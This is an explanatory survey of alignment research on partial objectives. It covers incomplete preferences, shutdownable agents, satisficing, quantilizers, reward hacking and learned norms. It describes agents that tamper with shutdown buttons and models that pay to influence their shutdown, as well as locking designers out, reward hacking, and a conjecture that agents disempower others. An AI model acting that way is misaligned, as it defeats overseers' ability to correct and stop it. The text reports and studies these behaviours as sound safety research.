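Philosophers distinguish ties from gaps with the small-improvement test. Suppose the tutor with the better grade lowers her price by one dollar. If the student had thought the two tutors equally good, she would now choose the discounted tutor. If she still cannot choose, and also could not choose if the other tutor had offered the discount instead, the tutors are incomparable for her.

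In the feed example, one feed has all four features at 5, and another has revenue and quality at 7 and diversity and well-being at 1. An agent that gives diversity and well-being a weight of exactly 0.5 scores both feeds at 15. Adding 0.1 units of revenue to either feed, without changing its other features, makes that feed win. If the designer has settled only that the weight lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the feeds are incomparable, because the second is better by 4 at a weight of 0 and the first is better by 4 at a weight of 1. They remain incomparable if either gains 0.1 units of revenue, because that doesn't change which feed is better at either weight.

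A gap can be temporary. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) uses incomparability to represent a decision maker who lacks information and wants to keep several options open until she has more.

### Many utility functions instead of one

The standard theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or considers them equally good. They conceded that this assumption can be doubted and suggested that a theory without it would need a utility with many dimensions, but they did not develop that theory.

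Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that drops the assumption. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, inaccurate about real people and hard to accept even as an ideal. He looked for a single function that agrees with every preference a person does have, so that if she prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility. (One of his theorems turned out to be false as stated, and Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave stronger assumptions that repair it.)

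Such a function has the same drawback as the numbers McGeachie and Doyle assigned to tutors. It scores incomparable options too, so nobody can tell from the scores which comparisons the person made and which the function added.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the gaps by using a set of utility functions. Their rule is

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in the set

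where p and q are lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results, and E_p(u) is the expected value of the function u under p. If some functions in the set score p higher and others score q higher, the lotteries are incomparable. Economists use the same test when they say that a change benefits a group only if it leaves no member worse off.

Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists whenever the preferences are transitive, continuous and satisfy independence, given a technical limit on the range of possible prizes. Transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Continuity means that preferences do not reverse suddenly in the limit of a series of tiny changes. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. These are essentially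 the standard assumptions without completeness.

### Choosing when the functions disagree

The set determines which options are better than others, but an agent also needs a rule for acting when no option beats all the others. In the feed example, suppose the weight on diversity and well-being can be anything from 0 to some upper limit, and the true weight is 1. The agent again changes A and B together, and C and D together.

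The most cautious rule is unanimity with a default. The agent leaves things as they are unless a change is an improvement under every utility function in the set. It can use the spare budget to raise revenue and quality to 3.74 while diversity and well-being stay at 6. From there, each extra unit of revenue means giving up about 0.62 units of diversity, which is a good trade only if diversity's weight is below 1.6. If the weights on diversity and well-being have an upper limit of 1, the agent keeps trading in small steps until all four features reach 5 and U is 20. If the limit is 2, it stops before making any of these trades, with U at 19.48. With no upper limit, it never lowers diversity or well-being, like an agent told to keep unstated features fixed.

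If the true utility belongs to the set, no change the agent makes can lower it, because every change must be an improvement under every function in the set. This holds even if the designer doesn't know which function is the true one. But the guarantee only rules out losses, and the size of the gains depends on the agent taking small steps. An agent that considered one large change could jump from the starting feed to one with revenue and quality just under 7 and the other features just over 1. Every weight from 0 to 1 ranks that feed above the start, yet U would barely rise above 16.

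A more permissive rule lets the agent choose any undominated option, meaning one that no available alternative beats under every function. With an upper limit of 1, the undominated options include the designer's best feed, at U = 20, and the feed with no diversity or well-being, which is best if their weight is 0. The rule therefore permits everything that an indifferent agent would do.

Minimax regret, which Zhang and colleagues' robot used to choose its questions, can also serve as a compromise between the functions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to agents whose reward function the user has specified only roughly, for example by giving an upper and a lower bound for each reward. An option's maximum regret is the furthest it falls short of the best option under any function in the set. The agent picks the option with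 the lowest maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier prefer this to planning for the worst case, which they find too conservative. Minimax regret also avoids the zero-point problem that affected worst-case planning for the feed, because it compares each result only with the best result under the same function.

The table shows the final true utility under each rule, from a starting value of 16.

| Upper limit on the weight | Unanimity, small steps | Any undominated feed | Minimax regret |
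|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.48 | 14.14 to 15.48 | 14.83 |
| 1 | 20 | 14.14 to 20 | 18.73 |
| 2 | 19.48 | 14.14 to 20 | 19.86 |
| 100 | 19.48 | 14.14 to 20 | 15.99 |

In the first row the true weight lies outside the set, and even the unanimous agent leaves the designer worse off than she began. Setting the upper limit too high does very little harm to the unanimous agent's results, but it distorts the choices of an agent that minimizes its maximum regret. If diversity might matter a hundred times as much as revenue, the largest possible regret comes from having too little diversity, so the minimax-regret agent gives up most of its revenue to avoid that. With no upper limit, it would reduce revenue and quality to zero.

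Minimax regret also depends on information that preferences don't contain. Multiplying one function in the set by ten leaves its ranking of the options unchanged but makes its regrets ten times as large. Dubra and colleagues prove that each function in a set can be rescaled separately and the set will still represent the same preferences. Rescaling doesn't change the result of requiring unanimity, but it can change the result of minimax regret. A designer who uses minimax regret therefore has to decide how to compare gains under one function with gains under another.

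Questions from the agent can at least narrow the set, but only if the designer can answer them. Regan and Boutilier's agent asks whether a particular reward is above a given value, or equal to it, and chooses its yes-or-no questions by how much they could reduce its regret. Suppose the feed agent starts with weights from 0 to 1 and learns that the weight is at least 0.5. Its maximum regret falls from 1.27 to 0.23, and U rises from 18.73 to 19.77.

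### Why some objectives may have no complete ranking

Eckersley thinks that a designer may not fill the gaps when an agent's decisions affect people's lives. His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Making a population of very happy people even happier, while adding many people whose lives are only just worth living, seems to make things no worse. Sharing the welfare equally at a low level then seems at least as good, if the numbers are chosen suitably. But now every life in an enormous population is barely worth living, and most people do not think this is better than the original. Philosophers have turned arguments like this into proofs that no complete ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible principles, because together the principles require a cycle of outcomes, each at least as good as the one before and one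 of them strictly better.

A ranking with gaps can break the cycle without contradicting any of the principles outright. Eckersley proves that such a ranking needs at least two gaps, because if only one comparison in the cycle were missing, it would follow from the others by transitivity.

He also considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. For a cycle of n principles, he proves that the system must give at least one principle a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. With four principles, that probability is at least 25%, so a system that reports near-certainty about all four has made an error. The proof does not determine which patients a hospital should treat first.

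Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with a fully certain, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because others might get in the way. He conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second is doubtful for an agent that acts on whatever its utility functions have in common, since money and computing power may be useful under nearly all of them.

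### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses incomplete preferences for a narrower purpose, to build agents that do not resist being switched off. He starts from a theorem about an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that, under the theorem's six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

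Making an agent consider running and stopping equally good would not reliably keep it from protecting itself. If it finds a way to do slightly better by continuing to run, the two options are no longer equal and it has a reason to avoid being stopped. The agent also cannot consider every long run equal to every short run. If it considered a long run equal to both a good short run and a bad one, it would have to consider the two short runs equal, and then it would have no reason to do its job well.

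Thornley proposes a gap instead. His agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call this the POST-Agents Proposal, after "preferences only between same-length trajectories". With some further conditions, it implies that when two plans could each lead to the same set of run lengths, the agent chooses the plan with the higher total

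Σ u(plan, given length l)

summed over those lengths. Unlike expected utility, this formula leaves out how likely each length is.

Suppose an agent collects coins and has an even chance of being shut down early. It would have 2 coins after a short run and 10 after a long one. It can spend one coin to tamper with the shutdown button, which raises the chance of a long run to 90%.

| Plan | Coins, short run | Coins, long run | Expected coins | Total over lengths |
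|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Tamper with the button | 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 10 |

An agent that maximises expected coins tampers with the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent does not, because tampering would lose it a coin however long it runs before shutdown. If tampering lost it nothing, its coin totals would be equal either way and the rule would not forbid tampering.

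Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to have this gap, using a reward function that Thornley and colleagues had introduced. Each agent plays the same small gridworld many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current run length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. They set λ at 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds, collecting everything in the third round earns 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent gains by varying its choice, and since it cannot remember what it did, it has to choose at random.

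On 200 gridworlds not seen in training, the agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another. Neutrality measures how evenly they chose between lengths, where 1 is an even split. They also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 0.96 for neutrality and collected everything available.

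The team's summary of the work, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a harder test in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These are large reductions in a situation unlike the training tasks, but a 30% chance of interfering with shutdown is far too high for an agent that could do serious harm.

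*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that blocking a shutdown always be a dominated option when shutdown is the right instruction, and that causing a shutdown be dominated when shutdown is not the right instruction.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's gap makes agents less useful. If a longer run would let an agent collect a thousand coins instead of two, a fully neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but they avoid it because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well.

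Thorstad also doubts that the gap is necessary. A person's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about harm may prefer to stop even if its preferences are complete. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also object to tampering with the button after a request, contrary to one of Thornley's six assumptions. Both replies work only if the agent has learned roughly the right values, while Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that have not.

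### Trading in circles

An older objection from economists is that an agent with incomplete preferences can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the feed agent considers weights from 0 to 1 and will accept any swap between incomparable feeds. It starts with a feed that has every feature at 5. It swaps this for a feed with revenue and quality at 7 and the rest at 1, then swaps that for a feed with every feature at 4.9, because each new feed is incomparable with the one it replaces. Every function in the set ranks the final feed below the first.

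The unanimous agent is safe from this because it never swaps one feed for another that is merely incomparable. For agents that do make such swaps, Thornley and others propose a policy of never accepting an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up the feed at 5 then refuses the feed at 4.9. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* cites several papers on incomplete preferences in sequences of choices, the earliest from 2005.

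The policy prevents the circle, but avoiding a sure loss this way can leave the agent worse off, depending on the true utility. With a true weight of 1, the agent that refuses the last swap stays at U = 16, while the agent that is money-pumped finishes at 19.6. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so two agents with identical preferences and options may choose differently because they turned down different things in the past.

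### Paralysis, and the pressure to fill the gaps

Eckersley himself worries that when options are incomparable, an agent is "left torn and unable to act". He lists possible responses, such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, but says none is ideal. How often an agent gets stuck depends on how wide the set is. For example, under unanimity, the feed that starts with its whole budget in use (revenue and quality at 2, the others at 6.78) is stuck at U = 17.56 if the weight could be above about 3.4.

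A wide set of possible weights also prevents repairs. In the feed that had been optimized for clicks for years, revenue and quality were at 6 and the other two features, diversity and well-being, were at 2. If the weight on diversity and well-being could be zero, the unanimous agent spends the spare budget on revenue and quality and stops at 17.56. If the designer can rule out weights below 0.5, the agent also restores some diversity and well-being and reaches 18.97. The designer can therefore get most of the benefit without choosing an exact weight.

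Unanimity can also waste opportunities that come one at a time. For example, two managers might both have to approve every change to the feed. One cares only about revenue, and the other values revenue and diversity equally.

| Change | Revenue | Diversity | Gain to first manager | Gain to second manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Both | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

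If the changes are considered separately, one manager or the other blocks each of them, although both managers would gain from making the two together. If they expect many such offers, they do better to agree in advance to accept both kinds. One way to do this is to value diversity half as much as revenue, which makes each change worth +1. An agent that followed this agreement would act as if it had a single complete utility function, and training that rewards good results over many decisions might produce such an agent.

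The same pressure applies to Thornley's agents. An agent rewarded for total coins does best by always choosing the longer run, so Thornley and colleagues had to design an unusual reward to keep it choosing at random. Their experiments show that training can create a gap in an agent's preferences. But a developer who then trained the agent on ordinary tasks, where running longer earns more, would be rewarding it for closing that gap.

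## The view that a partial utility should be optimised only a little at a time

A partial utility can be a good guide to small changes but not to large ones. In the feed example, an agent told to raise revenue helps the designer at first but later harms her, even though she was right about what a unit of revenue is worth. Some researchers conclude that designers should limit how far or how hard an agent optimises, and should revise its objective as conditions change.

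### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model revision as a series of rounds. At the start of each round, the designer looks at how the world has changed, then either switches the agent off or gives it a partial utility.

If she assumes the worst about the agent, she should switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). An agent that raises revenue by 0.01 and lowers well-being to zero increases its stated utility, but U falls from 16 to about 10. More frequent checks don't help, because the model doesn't limit how much the agent can destroy between checks.

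They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. More exactly, it avoids an outcome if some other possible outcome has at least as much stated utility, keeps every feature at least as close to its value at the start of the round, and keeps at least one feature closer. An efficient agent uses the feed's spare budget before it lowers diversity. After that, it lowers diversity only to gain more revenue or quality.

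With an efficient agent, the designer should state the features with the highest sensitivity (true utility gained per unit of budget). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and quality but 0.083 for diversity and well-being, so moving a little budget from diversity to revenue gains about three times as much true utility as it loses. By Theorem 3, if she states the most sensitive features, with weights that are right for the present state, then any small, efficient gain in stated utility is also a gain in true utility. If she stated diversity and well-being instead, true utility would begin to fall as soon as the spare budget ran out.

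The guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the present state. Suppose the agent raises revenue and quality by 0.5 each per week.

| Week | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | True utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 19.66 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.74 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 19.48 |
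| 10 | 7 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.5 | 16 |

The designer should stop the agent or revise its objective in week 6, when all four sensitivities are equal. If she checks every four weeks, she finds in week 8 that the agent has gone slightly too far, and she can add diversity and well-being to the objective for the next round. If she checks every ten weeks, no net gain remains by the first check.

By Proposition 4, each round improves on the last as long as the agent's speed multiplied by the time between checks is less than the distance over which Theorem 3 holds. The agent must not change the world faster than the designer can respond. An agent ten times as fast would lower diversity and well-being to zero in about a week, long before a monthly check. Slow measurement causes the same problem. If the designer's survey of well-being arrives four weeks late, she doesn't see week 6's balanced feed until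 week 10, when U is already back at 16.

The process can also stall. Suppose revenue, quality and diversity are all at 3 and well-being is at 8.54, which uses the whole budget and gives a U of 17.54. If the designer can state only two features, she has no clear pair to choose, because three are equally sensitive. An agent told to raise revenue and quality might do so by reducing diversity, which is worth just as much to the designer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 5 avoids this by pairing the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one and holding the rest fixed, so the process ends only when all the sensitivities are equal. But this requires an agent that is efficient and can also hold unstated features fixed, and they acknowledge that each is hard to achieve alone.

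All of this requires the designer to know which features are most sensitive and to keep track of them, including those she leaves out of the partial utility. She has to notice when a little more well-being has become worth more than a little more revenue, though she does not need an exact measure of well-being.

### Asking for enough

A designer could avoid some of this monitoring by telling the agent in advance when to stop. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing", which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes as aiming at an aspiration level rather than an optimum. A satisficing feed agent might aim for A + B = 10, the total in the designer's best feed.

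The agent can meet this target with all four features at 5, for a U of 20. It can also do so with revenue and quality at 5 and the other two at zero, but U is then only 10. This is worse than the 14.14 a maximiser would reach, because the agent has left half the budget unused. A target removes the agent's reason to sacrifice diversity for revenue beyond 10, but gives it no reason to preserve diversity.

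If the agent is also efficient, and changes the features in pairs as before, it stops with U at 20. But the designer still has to choose the right target. If the target is 4, the starting feed already meets it and the agent does nothing. If the target is 14, even the best result leaves diversity and well-being at 1 each, with U back at 16. No feed can reach a target of 15, and an agent that kept trying would behave much like a maximiser. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds that, in simple learning problems, an agent never settles on an action when its aspiration level is too high. It also examines adjusting the level from experience.

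*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its central hypothesis is that a response needs only to clear a threshold on secondary objectives such as harmlessness, and it suggests using GPT-4's judgements of competing responses to help set the threshold. A threshold could stop a model from sacrificing helpfulness for ever smaller gains in harmlessness, but it doesn't protect features that nobody listed, because those features have no threshold.

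An agent can also take drastic action to be nearly certain of meeting a modest target. For example, an agent that has to keep A + B at 10 might lock the designer out of the feed's settings so that she cannot lower revenue.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

An agent with a modest target usually has many ways to meet it and can choose a safer one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents a design for an agent that receives an "aspiration", a set of acceptable average results on several measures. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't try to get more fruit or a lower price than the aspiration requires.

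At each step, the agent calculates which average results it could still achieve after each action. It then picks an action it prefers for other reasons, such as safety. If this action would take the average outside the acceptable set, the agent randomises between it and actions that would bring the average back inside. Suppose the feed agent aims for an average A + B of 10 and prefers a plan that gives 8, while another plan gives 14. Choosing the first plan with probability two-thirds and the second with probability one-third makes the average 10.

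However, neither plan gives 10. If diversity and well-being are as high as each plan allows, the first leads to a U of 19.66 and the second to 16, for an average of 18.44 instead of 20. Dima and colleagues suggest that agents could favour actions whose results vary less.

They also propose safety criteria that do not depend on knowing what people value. One, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default way of behaving. They advise against minimising either one, since that would bring back the risks of optimisation. Instead, the agent chooses actions at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen. These criteria could steer an agent away from seizing control of a company's servers, but they might not detect a slow decline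 in community well-being.

The algorithm provably meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has an accurate model of its environment and the environment never returns to an earlier state. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, a post from the research project behind this work, adds the working hypothesis that engineers must write the decision procedure by hand rather than let it emerge from training. This rules out agents that consist of a single large neural network.

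### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

A satisficer could meet its target by building a second agent that maximises. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, mentions this objection and presents a design by MIRI's Jessica Taylor that might avoid it. Her agent, the quantilizer, starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility under the objective its designer gave it, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. If people would almost never build a maximiser to do the job, a quantilizer will rarely build one either.

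A quantilizer takes any particular action at most 1/q times as often as an ordinary person would. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The designer does not need to know what the harm is. Suppose human editors are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 changes to the feed. One would reduce well-being from 6 to 0, and the others would not affect it. The harmful change also raises A + B the most, so a maximiser chooses it.

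| Who chooses the change | Chance of the harmful change | Expected loss of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Human editor | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.06 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 6 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. If the feed's editors have spent years trying to increase clicks, their ordinary changes already harm well-being. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10% of those changes, ranked by revenue and quality. If an ordinary change reduces well-being by 0.5 units on average, the bound allows the quantilizer's changes to reduce it by up to 5 units on average.

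Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Split the true utility into the stated part and an unstated part, and let k be the average loss on the unstated part when people demonstrate the task. If the unstated part can never be positive, then

true utility ≥ stated utility − k/q

on average, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If an action can also improve the unstated part by up to c, the guarantee weakens by a further c × (1 − q)/q, because people's average may hide serious harms that other actions have offset. With q at 0.1 and c at 2, this subtracts another 18. If the possible improvement has no limit and neither does the possible harm, only straightforward imitation of people has any guarantee.

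Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a jumping robot received a reward for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also controlled the jumping robot much better than an agent that imitated the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one to which the guarantee applied.

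Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q can apply to each choice in a series. With q at 0.1, a sequence of three actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be for a person, even though no single action is more than ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. The designer still has to assume a limit on the expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

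### Stopping when the gains shrink

An agent can also optimise until the risk of going too far becomes too high, instead of copying ordinary behaviour. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimisation goes too far. They generated thousands of small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its earlier peak.

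They explain this geometrically. An agent first moves straight towards higher proxy reward. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and follow the edge, and its new direction may lower the true reward. In the feed, the agent reaches the edge when the spare budget runs out, but U does not start to fall until revenue passes 5.

Their stopping rule needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy could be. Treat the weights in each utility as an arrow, so that the feed's partial utility is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the true utility is (1, 1, 1, 1). The angle between these arrows is 45°. If θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible, the agent should stop when

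gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's arrow

Karwowski and colleagues measure distance by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Measuring it instead by changes in the four features gives these results for the feed.

| Largest angle the designer allows for | A and B when the agent stops (each) | C and D (each) | True utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3.74 | 6 | 19.48 |
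| 45° (the actual angle) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 30° | 6.12 | 3.54 | 19.32 |
| 5° | 7.04 | 0.62 | 15.32 |

If the designer gets the angle right, the agent stops at her best feed, even if she doesn't know which features she omitted. If she is overconfident and allows for only 5°, the agent keeps optimising until diversity and well-being are nearly gone.

In the experiments, the researchers gave the rule the correct angle, and it prevented every fall in true reward. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if most of the possibilities would keep rising.

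More recent research finds the same rise and fall in language models. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of such methods, any fall in true quality comes after a rise, and gives an algorithm for finding the best point to stop optimising. Developers also often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour during training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that results depart further from the ideal as this penalty gets weaker or the errors in the reward get larger.

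Gentler selection helps only somewhat. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests on models that control robots. Without any selection, a robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. When it chose randomly among 75 candidate actions, with high-scoring ones more likely to be picked, the better settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Choosing too randomly lost most of the gain, and no setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest rule violations under every type of scoring error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that developers should both limit optimisation and improve the reward, because weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward.

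### The cost of restraint

An agent that optimises less also gets less done, including on tasks where its objective is fine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that making agents optimise less strongly would restrict all of their planning and execution. It doubts that the safety gained would be worth the lost performance.

The report is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans. In myopic training, developers update the agent only on short-term results, and can use someone's approval of each step in place of long-term results. The report cites experiments in which this prevented language-model agents from learning to exploit a reward over several steps. Karwowski and colleagues also found that proxies did less damage when agents were short-sighted. But approval protects well-being only if the person giving it can tell how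 each change to the feed affects well-being.

Frequent revision has drawbacks. If an agent works twice as fast, the designer has to check on it twice as often, and each check covers features she left out of the utility function because they were hard to measure. She might reasonably automate the checks, but the automated checker would need its own list of features.

Competition adds pressure to relax the limits. A feed with all four features at 5 earns 5 units of revenue, while a rival that maximises revenue and quality earns 7.07, or 41% more. If users eventually leave a feed that makes them unhappy, the rival's lead won't last. Until then, the owner of the restrained feed knows exactly how much revenue she is giving up but only roughly what she is getting in return.

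## The view that learned common sense can fill the gaps

People often give one another incomplete instructions, and the results are usually fine. Someone who hires a cleaner doesn't mention the vase in the hall, because the cleaner already knows not to break it. An agent with the same background knowledge could work from a short list of stated features and fill in the rest itself, so its designer would not need to restrict its choices as tightly as a quantilizer does. Language models have learned a great deal from their training text about what people want, but they won't necessarily act on that knowledge.

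### How people complete a contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance, and economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write one. Even a contract that looks complete, such as a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, has gaps. The parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

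Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts apply to rewards too. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and thinking through more of them takes time. Parties may care about things no court could verify, just as a designer may care about something no known training method can reward. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or trust a court to settle a dispute with better information than they have now. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful engineers.

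Their main example is a robot that has learned to move boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When a vase is later put in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, because her contract includes terms implied by courts and custom as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. Her actual reward is therefore her pay for the boxes minus an unwritten penalty for breaking the vase.

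Implied terms protect the worker as well. If her employer locks her out, nobody will expect her to finish the job. Both sides can predict roughly how a neutral outsider would fill a gap, so both are willing to sign an agreement they know is incomplete.

A designer might try to write these norms into the agent, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Suppose the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients. Then nobody cares if the vase breaks. But if the vase is sacred, the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The agent therefore needs to predict which actions the community would condemn in each situation, and it needs a reason to avoid them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving machines a counterpart to human guilt and shame, a loss that applies whenever the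 agent predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

An agent with learned common sense could let the customer eat his sushi and still rescue the vase. No baseline for measuring side effects can do both on its own. But norms don't cover everything a designer cares about, such as how much ad revenue the owner of a feed should give up for more diverse content.

For cases like the feed, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an idea from the economics of property. When a contract can't cover an agent's most important decisions, the best arrangement may be to sell the agent the business, so that the agent bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI system is a reward that depends on the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs on a social network could earn rewards for the size of the network, ad revenue and recruitment, and lose them for bad publicity. When Google's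 software tagged black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all such measures. This approach protects an unstated feature only if damage to it eventually harms the company.

### What language models changed

In 2018, an AI system that could read human norms was still a research proposal. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had gone a long way towards providing one. Barnett was responding to writers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that specifying human values would be hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the problem with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the broom's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".

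Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from providing a function that people can consult. An AI system that merely understood what people value might lie about it or stay silent. But GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good. In principle, an engineer could connect a similar, later model to an agent and have the agent maximise the model's verdicts. Barnett adds that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean, even when their words could mean something else.

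He thinks a model only has to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the wish left out what the man in the wheelchair would have said about each way of getting his mother out of the building. Any ordinary person would reject the gas explosion, and so would GPT-4.

In the feed example, an agent that gave diversity and well-being half or double their true weight still reached 18.97 out of a possible 20, so a language model could estimate those weights quite badly and still be useful.

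A year later, Barnett accepted that his careless wording had led readers to misunderstand him. His point was that people around 2015 expected an AI system to pursue a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, and that current language models don't usually treat instructions this way. He had never claimed that MIRI expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. One reviewer of the essay agreed that opinion had shifted, recalling that in 2007 people thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, and that by the time one existed it would be too late to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach this level of language ability so early.

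### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that the main difficulty is getting an AI system to care about human values once it knows them. Soares says he has long thought that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing a powerful system at any chosen aim. Yudkowsky tells Barnett, as he does in his note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, that all the complexity has to get into the agent's preferences. He says an accurate model of what people want is like smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but don't address the main obstacle.

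*If AIs are trained on human data*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that human concepts may become part of an AI system's drives. It argues that most versions of this would still end badly for people, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target.

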